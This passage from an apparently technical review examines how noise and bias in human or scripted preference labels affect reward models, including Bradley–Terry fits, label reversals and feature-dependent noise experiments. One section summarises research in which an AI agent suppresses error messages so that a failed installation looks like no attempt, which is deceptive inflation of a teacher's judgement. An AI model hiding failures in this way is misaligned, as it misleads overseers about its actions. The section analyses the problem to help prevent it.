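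A fair test uses the same pairs for every teacher and adjusts each teacher's noise until they all mislabel the same share of pairs. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pairs with gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The table shows how often each of four matched teachers would be wrong.

| Reward gap | Gaussian | Logistic | Cauchy | Uniform label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 34.0% | 19.6% |
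| 1 | 27.6% | 26.9% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 11.9% | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 19.6% |
| All pairs | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 19.6% |

Any difference between the resulting reward models would now come from where the errors fall. The Gaussian and logistic teachers are again nearly indistinguishable, while uniform label noise puts far more errors on the easy pairs. A researcher could add a fifth teacher whose errors depend on a feature, such as one that errs only when the worse answer is longer, and tune it to the same 19.6% error rate. A later section covers experiments with errors of this kind.

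Teachers matched on their share of wrong labels can still differ in how serious their errors are. In this example, following the teacher's choice loses an average of 0.18 gold reward per pair with Gaussian errors and 0.37 with uniform label noise. A researcher who matched the lost reward instead would have to make the Gaussian teacher mislabel more pairs. Reporting both the share of wrong labels and the lost reward would let readers see which better explains the results.

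The teachers' error rates can also stop matching during training. In B-Pref, the clips come from a policy that keeps changing, and some algorithms select pairs for which the predicted preference is uncertain. If the clips in those pairs have similar true rewards, the stochastic teacher's error rate rises while the mistaken teacher's stays at 10%. Training all the reward models on one fixed set of pairs prevents this.

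The amounts of the two kinds of noise can be roughly matched for the graded preferences too. Replacing 25% of labels at random moves labels by an average of 0.4 to 0.8 levels, depending on where they started. Shifting every label moves each one by one level, or by half a level at the ends of the scale, so the total movement is similar or larger. Yet the shifted labels scored higher on RewardBench (84.6% against 80.4%) and only slightly lower on RM-Bench (64.7% against 65.5%). The large contrast between the two kinds of noise therefore mostly disappears on RM-Bench when the amounts are closer.

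### Scripted teachers and real people

Tests with a scripted teacher show what happens if people err in a particular way, but not whether they do. The few direct comparisons with people have had mixed results.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. One version learned from an oracle's labels, and another from the majority vote of 50 people on each pair of clips. In the first round, when both versions used the same clips, the majority label matched the oracle's in 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

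Despite these differences, the policies performed almost equally well until the last round of feedback. After the first round, the crowd's policies were actually better on all three tasks, which the researchers attribute to the crowd's use of ties. The oracle never declared one. After the last round, the oracle's policies pulled ahead:

| Task | Normalised return, crowd | Normalised return, oracle |
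|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. Yet people agreed with one another more in the later rounds than in the first. The crowd may instead have had a slightly different goal from the one the gold reward encodes. The policy trained to walk from human feedback learned to run, with both feet off the ground at times. The gold reward determines which policy counts as better, so the comparison favours the teacher programmed with it.

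A method's score with a scripted teacher can overestimate or underestimate how well it will do with human teachers. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), several existing methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones on some easy tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with scripted teachers than with human ones.

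Realistic noise settings also can't be found by simulation alone. B-Pref's mistaken teacher, with ε = 0.1, would give the same answer twice in 82% of repeated comparisons if its mistakes were independent. When people repeated their chatbot comparisons after three days, they gave the same answer only 68% of the time. Raising ε to 0.2 would reproduce that figure, but so would using a stochastic teacher with a suitable β, and only more data from people could show which teacher is more realistic.

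## What happens when errors are random but not Gaussian?

Reward models trained on labels from B-Pref's stochastic and mistaken teachers learn different reward gaps between items, but with enough labels both rank the items correctly. This also holds for many other teachers. Suppose each error in perceived value is drawn independently from the same distribution for every item and teacher, whether that distribution is Gaussian, lopsided or so heavy-tailed that it has no mean. With enough well-spread comparisons, a flexible reward model still ranks the items correctly, but it usually learns the wrong reward gaps.

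### The better item still wins most of the time

Suppose A has a higher true reward than B. B can win only if the error difference, D = error(B) − error(A), is at least as large as the reward gap. D is symmetric around zero even if the errors are skewed, because swapping two independent errors from the same distribution changes no probabilities.

It follows that B's upsets, where D ≥ gap, are exactly as likely as cases where D ≤ −gap, and A wins all of the latter. A also wins whenever D lies between −gap and gap. Ignoring exact ties, this gives

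P(A preferred to B) = 1/2 + 1/2 × P(−gap < D < gap).

The second term is positive for any gap above zero, because two independent draws from the same distribution always have some chance of landing close together.

Suppose a teacher perceives an item's value correctly 90% of the time and overrates it by 10 otherwise. The average error is +1, and the errors are far from Gaussian. If A is better by 1, B wins only when the teacher overrates B and not A, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time, so A wins the other 91%. Any gap below 10 gives the same 91%, so we can learn from the labels which item is better but almost nothing about how much better it is.

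The better item, A, is also more likely to win each comparison under Cauchy errors. At unit scale, it wins 65% of comparisons at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 5. With enough independent comparisons, a majority vote reliably picks A as long as its chance of winning each one is above one half. Even at the smaller gap, the majority of 101 comparisons picks A 99.9% of the time.

So for every pair, more than half of the labels are correct, and the order that agrees with the most labels is the true one. This argument fails if the items have different error distributions, as in the earlier example where three equally good items beat one another in a cycle.

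### How far the right order is enough

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* turns this idea into a goal for reward models called order consistency, which means ranking items in the same order as the true reward. It assumes only that a teacher's probability of labeling a pair correctly is between 0.5 and 1 and rises with the reward gap. The probit and Bradley–Terry models meet this condition, and so do Cauchy errors.

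The paper also proves a guarantee for a reward model that closely matches noisy labels. Suppose the model disagrees with at most a share δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15 and δ is below 1, and teachers are nearly always right on all but a share κ of the pairs. The model then orders at least

1 − 4ε − δ − κ

of the pairs correctly. This is less useful than it sounds. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model has to match 99.5% of the labels, and the guarantee is 70% minus κ. No choice of ε and δ guarantees more than 50% unless the model matches over 98.4% of the labels. People don't match even their own earlier choices that often, so ordinary preference data are far too noisy for the theorem. The argument about majorities still applies to such data, but it requires many labels.

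The paper also argues that a reward model that ranks answers correctly is good enough for optimisation, since the best answer still gets the highest reward. That holds for picking the best of several answers, but it can fail when training maximises average reward. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 4 and 10, and learned rewards of 0, 2 and 3. One policy always gives the middle answer, and another gives the worst and the best equally often. The second policy has the higher average true reward (5 against 4) but the lower average learned reward (1.5 against 2), so training would favour the first policy even though it is worse.

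### What Bradley–Terry learns from other kinds of noise

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the average KL divergence between the true preference rates and the model's predicted rates, even when the data don't follow Bradley–Terry. The average weights each pair by how often the dataset compares it. The fitted model therefore predicts the closest rates, by this measure, that any assignment of scores can produce.

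If two items are compared only with each other, the model can match their preference rate p exactly by learning a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). The table shows this gap for three kinds of error, each with a scale of 1.

| True gap | Gaussian errors | Exponential errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.49 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 2.62 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 8.50 | 5.69 | 1.98 |
| Largest gap ÷ smallest | 7.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

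The true ratio in the last row is 5. Bradley–Terry exaggerates large gaps relative to small ones when the errors are Gaussian, and compresses them in the other two cases. The figure of 8.50 holds only for a huge dataset. A smaller dataset would probably contain no reversed labels at that gap, so the learned gap would depend on when the developer stopped training.

With more than two items, Bradley–Terry still ranks them in the correct order if the dataset compares every pair equally often. It then ranks items by their total number of wins, and an item with a higher true reward wins more often against every opponent.

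When some pairs are compared more often than others, a Bradley–Terry model can rank items in the wrong order, however many labels it has. Suppose items O, M, Y and X have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 5, each judged with an independent unit-scale Cauchy error, and the dataset compares only X with O, M with O, and Y with M. X beats O 88% of the time, while M beats O and Y beats M 75% of the time. With O's score fixed at 0, the model gives M 1.10, Y 2.20 and X 1.98, so it wrongly ranks Y above X. This happens because, with these errors, the model shrinks large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. Comparing X with Y often enough would correct the order.

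*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* points out that each answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. The reward model has to rank most answers against others they were never compared with, using the features they share.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their theory with 16 simulated items whose true scores lay between −1 and 1. They trained a small neural network on two kinds of comparisons, one that followed the Bradley–Terry model and one that didn't.

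| Measure | Comparisons | Bradley–Terry data | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in scores | 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Error in scores | 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Error in preference rates | 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| Error in preference rates | 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

More data corrected the scores in both cases, but the predicted rates stayed further from the truth when Bradley–Terry was false. The researchers built the second dataset so that the closest Bradley–Terry scores were the true ones. Their experiment therefore confirms what the method converges to, but it doesn't show that scores or rankings stay correct when Bradley–Terry fails in other ways.

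The number of labels needed also depends on two quantities. One is the true score gap between the items in a pair, because the model orders them correctly whenever its error in estimating that gap is smaller than the gap itself. The other is what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test.

Connectivity may matter more than the share of wrong labels. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback questions, with labels from a strong reward model. Training on SHP gave 78.4% accuracy and training on PKU-SafeRLHF gave 74.8%, although Cleanlab, a rough guide to error, had flagged far more of SHP's samples as suspect. SHP's connectivity to the test set was about 18 times PKU-SafeRLHF's. But PKU-SafeRLHF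 focuses on safety and UltraFeedback mostly doesn't, so the difference in subject matter alone could explain the result.

### Reversed labels limit the learned gap

Uniform label noise enters after the teacher has formed a preference, for instance when the teacher clicks the wrong button. Suppose a teacher would choose A with probability p, and a slip reverses the label with probability e. The recorded label favours A if the teacher chose A and didn't slip, or chose B and slipped. The rate is

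p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Even if A is so much better that p is practically 1, the rate can't exceed 1 − e. The largest gap Bradley–Terry can learn from the pair is therefore

ln((1 − e)/e).

The limit is 2.2 when 10% of labels are reversed and 0.85 when 30% are. In the table, the teacher's choices follow a unit-scale Bradley–Terry model before any labels are reversed.

| True gap | 1% reversed | 10% reversed | 30% reversed |
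|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4.08 | 2.14 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Limit | 4.60 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

At 10% noise, the model can hardly distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10. A slightly wrong answer and a dangerously wrong one might then score almost equally far below a good answer.

The limit applies to each pair separately. If items with true rewards of 0, 5 and 10 are compared equally often, 10% noise makes the better item win about 90% of the time in every pair. No three Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce that same rate in all three pairs, so the model learns gaps of 1.6 between neighbours and 3.2 between the extremes. The larger gap exceeds 2.2 but is still far below the true gap of 10.

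As long as slips reverse fewer than half of the labels, the better item still gets the majority of labels, but learning the order takes more of them. For closely matched items, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels reversed. This factor is about 1.6 at 10% noise and 6.3 at 30%.

### The cost of one badly wrong label

So far we have assumed that the developer has plenty of labels. In a small dataset, a single mistake on an easy pair can distort the reward model, and the amount of distortion depends on the link function the developer assumes. The next table adds the Cauchy link to the earlier comparison of probit and logistic losses. Each entry is the loss from one label that favours the lower-scored item. The standardised gap is the reward gap divided by the scale of the difference between two errors. For Gaussian errors, that scale is the standard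 deviation of the difference, s√2.

| Standardised gap | Probit | Logistic, matched | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 17.0 | 3.5 |

The Cauchy loss grows with the logarithm of the gap, far more slowly than the other two. Under Gaussian errors, a reversal at a standardised gap of 5 should occur about once in 3.5 million labels, so in a probit model such a label is strong evidence that the scores are wrong. Under Cauchy errors, one label in 16 is reversed at that gap, so a reversal is only weak evidence against the scores.

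The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the reward model during training. At a standardised gap of 5, the slope with which a wrong label pulls the two scores together is 5.2 under probit, 1.7 under logistic and 0.19 under Cauchy. At a gap of 10, the probit slope rises to 10.1, the logistic slope stays at 1.7 and the Cauchy slope falls to 0.10, so a wrong label changes a Cauchy model less when the model's scores contradict it more strongly.

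The link function also affects how much reversed labels compress the learned reward gaps. If slips reverse 1% of labels on a very easy pair, the probit model learns a standardised gap of 2.3, the logistic model 2.7 and the Cauchy model 32.

Assuming heavy-tailed errors, such as Cauchy errors, protects a reward model from teachers' gross mistakes but leads it to exaggerate gaps when teachers are reliable. If the errors are really Gaussian and the standardised gap is 3, the better item wins 99.87% of the time, and a Cauchy model would need a gap of about 236 to produce that win rate. A later section considers losses designed for noisy labels.

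### Ratings are more exposed than comparisons

Ratings contain more information than comparisons if the errors are Gaussian. When two items are nearly equal and the errors have a standard deviation of s = 1, n ratings of each item give an estimate of the gap between them with a variance of 2/n. An estimate from n comparisons has a variance of π/n, which is 1.6 times as large. At a gap of 3, the variance from ratings is still 2/n, but the variance from comparisons rises to about 19/n because nearly all the comparisons come out the same way.

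A few gross errors are enough to reverse this advantage. Suppose 1% of perceived values have errors with a standard deviation of 30 instead of 1, perhaps because the teacher misread the answer. The variance from ratings rises tenfold, to 20/n. For the nearly equal items, the variance from comparisons rises only from 3.1/n to 3.3/n, because each gross error can reverse at most one label.

Averaging ratings doesn't help when the errors are Cauchy. The average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, because errors large enough to shift even an average of many ratings keep occurring. Suppose the errors have unit scale and A is better than B by 1. A developer who collects 1,000 ratings of each item and compares the averages will pick A 65% of the time, the same as with one rating each. The median would converge to the right value, but least squares,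 the standard way to fit ratings, estimates the mean.

Real rating scales are bounded, which limits how far one extreme rating can move an average. In an average of 100 ratings, a single rating of 1,000 for an item that deserves 5 would move the average by about 10 points. On a scale from 1 to 10, a single wrong rating for that item could move it by at most 0.05. The average also converges as more ratings are added, because bounded ratings have finite variance.

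It settles on a distorted value, though. Suppose teachers have unit-scale Cauchy errors and report 10 whenever the perceived value is above 10, and 1 whenever it is below 1. With unlimited ratings, the averages are:

| True reward | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.07 |
| 6 | 5.93 |
| 9 | 8.38 |
| 10 | 8.98 |

The order is right, because for any given error a better item never gets a lower rating. The gaps shrink, especially near the top of the scale, where a true difference of 1 becomes 0.60.

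### Experiments with random errors

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* contains the largest experiment on the amount of noise, with more than 12,000 training runs. Existing reward models served as the simulated teachers and supplied the gold reward. They labelled pairs of answers from six language models, and each label was correct with probability σ(β × gap). Across six values of β from 0.5 to 10, between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. The test measured how much the gold reward improved when each learned reward model chose the best of 500 answers to a prompt.

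One experiment compared Bradley–Terry with a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether the teacher chose it. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifier's performance fell less, and it became the better of the two. All the noise was logistic, so Bradley–Terry did worse at higher error rates even though its assumption about the teacher was exactly right. Evidently, having the correct noise model is not the only thing that matters when data are limited. The experiment varied only the steepness of the logistic curve, so it can't show how other shapes of error would affect the results.

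The same study found that comparing answers to different prompts can reduce the error rate without better teachers, because such answers tend to differ more in reward. A teacher who follows unit-scale Bradley–Terry labels 67% of pairs correctly if the reward gaps are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and 78% if the standard deviation is 2. In the experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. The benefit depends on the kind of noise, because larger gaps don't prevent a teacher from clicking the wrong button. People might also find it harder to compare a recipe with legal advice than with another recipe, a difficulty the simulated teachers didn't have.

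Mikkola and colleagues varied the shape of the errors when they tested their method on three two-dimensional probability distributions. The simulated expert's errors were exponential, Gumbel or Gaussian, while the learner always assumed Gumbel errors with a scale of 0.78. The table shows results with the noise parameter set to 0.78 for all three experts. It gives the average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn the learned distribution into the true one.

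| Target | Exponential | Gumbel, as assumed | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moon | 0.266 | 0.366 | 0.318 |
| Two moons | 0.348 | 0.440 | 0.345 |
| Ring | 0.423 | 0.387 | 0.430 |

Results varied between repetitions by about 0.07 to 0.16, so the wrong error distribution did no clear harm, but more noise usually did. Raising the scale of the Gumbel errors to 5 increased the distance to 0.599, 0.500 and 0.449 on the three targets. All three error distributions are light-tailed, so the experiment doesn't cover the Cauchy case, where theory predicts the most trouble. The experiment also used simple shapes rather than a reward model for language.

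Assuming the right noise distribution doesn't guarantee a good policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), the simulated teacher followed the Boltzmann rule that the reward model assumed. Ordinary RLHF was still unstable in one of the tasks, a small gridworld where the agent waters tomatoes, because small changes in the learned reward could cause large changes in the policy. The temperature of a Boltzmann teacher sets the amount of noise, and doubling it has the same effect on labels as halving every reward gap. At a gap of 2, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would reduce the share of correct labels from 88% to 73%. The ranking of the options would stay the same, but closely matched pairs would need about four times as many labels to rank as reliably.

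*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports the oldest of these experiments and the only one with human teachers. The researchers trained agents to play nine video games from demonstrations and comparisons between 1.7-second clips. The human teachers mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. When a simulated teacher made mistakes at similar rates, performance changed little in most games but dropped significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes may do more harm in that game because points are rare, so most pairs of clips are ties and few labels carry any information. The training loss already allowed for a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, so performance might have dropped more with a standard loss.

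Ibarz and colleagues add that, even with error-free labels, a reward model needs comparisons with clips of intermediate value to learn how much more a 100-point clip is worth than an 11-point clip.

Random mistakes explained only part of the difference between human and simulated teachers. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised the character's deaths, which don't affect the game's score, and the agent became passive. These judgements were systematic, so the results above for random errors don't apply to them.

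## What happens when errors depend on what is being judged?

When people judging Montezuma's Revenge consistently penalised deaths, the reward model learned to penalise them too. A reward model can learn any systematic error in this way, because it is trained to predict teachers' labels and systematic errors are predictable.

### A bias becomes part of the reward

Suppose a teacher follows the unit-scale Bradley–Terry model but overrates long answers, adding 0.3 to an answer's perceived value for every 100 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). Answer A has a true reward of 1.0 and is 100 tokens long. Answer B has a true reward of 0.8 and is 400 tokens long. Before any random error, the teacher values A at 1.3 and B at 2.0, so the teacher prefers B in σ(0.7) ≈ 67% of comparisons.

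Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to favour B wrongly. It does so 88% of the time with 11 independent labels and 99.98% of the time with 101. Without the bias, A would win 55% of comparisons, and enough labels would show that A is better.

In general, if b is the teacher's bias,

P(A preferred to B) = σ([reward(A) + b(A)] − [reward(B) + b(B)]).

The labels depend only on the sum of reward and bias. A teacher who overrates length therefore gives the same labels as an unbiased teacher for whom length really is worth 0.3 per 100 tokens. With enough labels, a flexible reward model learns the sum, and testing it on more labels from the same teacher won't reveal the bias.

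The bias reverses a pair only if it favours the worse answer by more than the reward gap. Suppose the reward gaps in a dataset have a standard deviation of 1, the length differences have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and both are Gaussian and unrelated. The learned reward then puts about 17% of pairs in the wrong order, even with unlimited labels. Yet the bias only lowers the share of correct labels from about 67% to 66%. Most of the wrong labels come from random error, which averages out, so the share of wrong labels is a poor measure of the lasting damage they do.

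The bias toward longer answers reverses the preference in fewer pairs when longer answers also tend to be better than when they tend to be worse, and mostly exaggerates the gap in quality between the two answers.

### Errors that average zero can still reverse a ranking

A teacher's errors can average zero for every item and still produce the wrong order. Suppose item A has a true reward of 1 and teachers always perceive it correctly. They perceive item B as worth 2 with probability 0.6 and as worth −3 otherwise. B's average perceived value is

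0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0,

so if its true reward is 0, the errors on B average zero too. A is better by 1, but it loses 60% of comparisons. Bradley–Terry learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of B.

B might be a fluent answer with a flaw that 60% of teachers overlook and the rest punish severely. Comparisons record which answer each teacher prefers but not how strongly, so the severe judgements get no extra weight. This limits the damage from one wildly wrong judgement, but it also discards the strength of judgements that are right. Ratings would give the right order here, because their averages approach 1 and 0.

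A pair can be reversed in this way only if the errors are skewed differently for different items. Unequal spread alone isn't enough. If the errors on both items are independent and symmetric around zero, their difference is symmetric too, so the better item wins at least half the time.

### How wrong can the assumed teacher be?

Developers will never have a perfect model of their teachers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. They studied demonstrations rather than comparisons, so the learner watches what a person does. The learner assumes that the person tends to choose higher-value actions and picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They measured how wrong the model is by the KL divergence between the person's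 actual distribution of actions and the assumed one.

Their first theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset. However small a divergence from the assumed model we allow, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation, yet whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible settings.

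In the paper's example, a person chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). Low numbers are best when θ is near 0, and high numbers are best when θ is near 1. This person's θ is near 0, but they have an unusual preference for a tiny interval around a = 1, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person chooses a number inside it only about 3 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence from the assumed model is about 0.006. But if the dataset consists of a single choice from that interval, the learner concludes that θ is near 1.

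The second theorem gives a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

Here the divergence is measured at the true reward and averaged over the situations the person encounters. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere with a curvature of at least c. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.2.

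With unlimited data, the bound can be proved in a few steps. At the true parameters, the assumed model's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by the KL divergence, so the fitted parameters can lower the loss by at most that much. Let d be the distance between the true and fitted parameters. Because the loss has a curvature of at least c, it is at least cd²/2 higher at the true parameters than at the fitted ones. So cd²/2 is at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

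The two theorems are compatible because they cover different data and different people. In the first, an adversary designs the person around a particular dataset, which may contain actions that this person hardly takes. The second averages over the datasets a person would produce, and almost none of them would contain the strange choice near 1. Log-concavity also excludes people whose probability of an action jumps at one value of the reward.

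Ordinary behaviour can violate log-concavity too. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best choice when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As the parameter rises, moving up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which cannot happen under log-concavity.

They also derived bounds on the divergence for two specific biases, but these can be very loose. For a person who undervalues the future, the bound is

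2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)],

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and actual discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.9, this comes to 1,200. In the grid experiments, the reward parameter was between 1 and 4, so the squared error could never exceed 9 anyway.

The experiments are more informative than those bounds. Simulated people undervalued the future, underestimated the role of chance, misjudged the thrust of a lunar lander or were still learning to fly it. In each case, small divergences went with small reward errors. The researchers then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early, and trained a policy to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect flying towards this policy. But the unknown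 reward in every experiment was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas a reward model for language can be wrong in far more ways.

The short argument for the bound also works for Bradley–Terry comparisons if the reward is a weighted sum of features that vary enough between items. But a small error in the parameters can still matter. In the earlier length example, the KL divergence between the biased teacher's choices and an unbiased teacher's is only about 0.04 per comparison, and the learned weight on length is wrong by only 0.3 per 100 tokens, yet that error misorders 17% of pairs.

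### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied larger departures from the assumed model in *Human irrationality*, again using demonstrations. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways by changing the equation a rational planner uses to value its options. In one set of tests, the true reward was one of 64 possible settings, and the learner calculated the probability of each from the simulated person's behaviour.

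The learner's score is −ln(probability it gives to the true setting), so lower is better. A learner that ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 settings as equally likely scores ln 64 = 4.16. When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes scored worse than this, because a wrong model can make the learner confident in a wrong answer. For instance, a learner that gives the true setting a probability of 1% scores 4.61.

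In one case, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as valuable as the distant one.

In many of the tests, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed a noisy-rational teacher. Even modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. Modelling the bias could also help with B-Pref's short-sighted teacher, who gives less weight to earlier steps in a clip. If the developer knew the weights and used them when adding up the learned rewards, the teacher's choices would no longer be misleading.

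A biased person can reveal more about the reward than a rational one, if the learner knows the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward settings. A learner with no information would score ln 4 = 1.386.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Learner's score |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 |

The most far-sighted driver behaved almost the same way under all four settings, so it revealed almost nothing. The short-sighted drivers overtook by leaving the road, but only when speed mattered enough to them. These results come from simulated people whose bias the learner knew exactly, which no developer can expect with real teachers.

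The conclusion is consistent with that of Hong and colleagues, though it seems more pessimistic. Their bound on the reward error grows with the distance between the person and the assumed model, and many of the biases in this study are large.

### Teachers who see only part of what happened

A teacher can also judge everything they see correctly and still be systematically wrong, because something important is hidden from them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case for comparisons. In its model, the teacher sees a record of each of two behaviours by an AI system, forms a belief about what probably happened, and chooses between them based on the rewards expected under that belief, with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise in the choice. If the developer assumes that the teacher saw everything, and each course of events always leaves the same record, the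 reward model learns the value the teacher believes the behaviour has rather than its true value.

In their main example, an AI agent has installed graphics drivers on a computer and can now try to install a second program. The teacher sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Suppose an openly reported failure scores 5 points lower than stopping after the drivers, and a hidden failure scores 10 points lower. The table shows the values a reward model would learn, depending on how likely the teacher thinks a hidden failure is when the log shows no attempt.

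| What happened | True value | Learned value, 20% suspicion | Learned value, 80% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| It failed openly | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| It hid a failure | −10 | −2 | −8 |

A trusting teacher's labels make a hidden failure look better than an open one. A suspicious teacher's labels remove that incentive to hide failures, but they also make stopping look worse than trying and failing in full view. The agent may then attempt an installation that will probably fail, to avoid appearing to hide something.

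Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the policy that does best on the learned reward isn't truly the best one, it must show at least one of the two when compared with the best policy. The reason is an identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

A policy with a lower true value can look as good as the best policy only if the teacher overestimates it more or underestimates it less. The theorem therefore classifies the possible failures but doesn't show how common they are. Here, "deceptive" describes the effect on the teacher's beliefs, whether or not the agent intends it.

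Modelling the teacher's beliefs can help, as modelling a bias did in the previous study. If the learner knows what the teacher would believe after each log, it can sometimes recover the true value of every sequence of events, up to a constant. It recovers these values fully in a second example, about installing Python packages. If the learner's model of the beliefs is slightly wrong, the values it recovers are still approximately right.

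It fails in the graphics example, where a success with error messages switched on leaves the same log as a success with them suppressed. Suppose a teacher who sees this log thinks there's a 25% chance that messages were suppressed. Adding 3 to the reward for success with messages suppressed and subtracting 1 from the reward for success with messages on leaves the teacher's expected reward unchanged, because 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. Every label keeps the same probability, so the labels can't rule out a reward function that favours suppressing errors.

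The work is theoretical, and its teachers are idealised except that they have a limited view of what the agent does. Lang and colleagues expect real teachers to cause problems at least as bad. They show that the discrepancy would disappear if the teacher knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call that case unrealistic.

### Experiments with feature-dependent noise

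Label noise is feature-dependent when the probability of a wrong label depends on properties of the items compared. Even Gaussian errors produce feature-dependent noise, because they reverse more labels on pairs whose items are close in value. The dependence matters for learning when the probability of a wrong label exceeds one half for some pairs, because repeated labels of those pairs then converge on the wrong answer.

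Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several such patterns on simulated robots. A scripted teacher compared clips by their gold reward, and the researchers then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels according to one of these rules:

- *Similarity noise* affects pairs of clips that resemble each other, judged either by their raw data or by a neural network's compressed version of them.
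- *Magnitude noise* affects pairs that differ a lot in one physical quantity, such as the force at the robot's joints.
- *Margin noise* affects pairs to which the reward model currently gives nearly equal scores.
- *Hybrid noise* combines margin noise with similarity or magnitude noise.
- *Adversarial noise* affects the pairs where a wrong label would agree best with the reward model's current prediction.

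The main experiments used RIME, a training method that tries to filter out wrong labels. The table gives the average final return over five runs with 40% of labels reversed. The first three tasks involve walking or running, and the other three use a robot arm. The similarity column is based on raw data.

| Task | Uniform | Similarity | Magnitude | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 309 | 270 | 114 | 2 |
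| Walker | 120 | 360 | 271 | 113 |
| Quadruped | 102 | 89 | 107 | 120 |
| Sweep Into | 220 | 404 | 1,792 | 37 |
| Hammer | 972 | 732 | 2,755 | 451 |
| Button Press | 1,238 | 548 | 2,907 | 68 |

Margin noise did the most damage overall. On HalfCheetah, it prevented any learning at 40%, and at 30% the return was already only 182, compared with 473 under uniform noise. One likely reason is that uniform noise at 40% leaves every label with a 60% chance of being correct, while margin noise makes all the labels on the selected pairs wrong. The reward model also has no firm prediction for these pairs, so the wrong labels can easily change its predictions.

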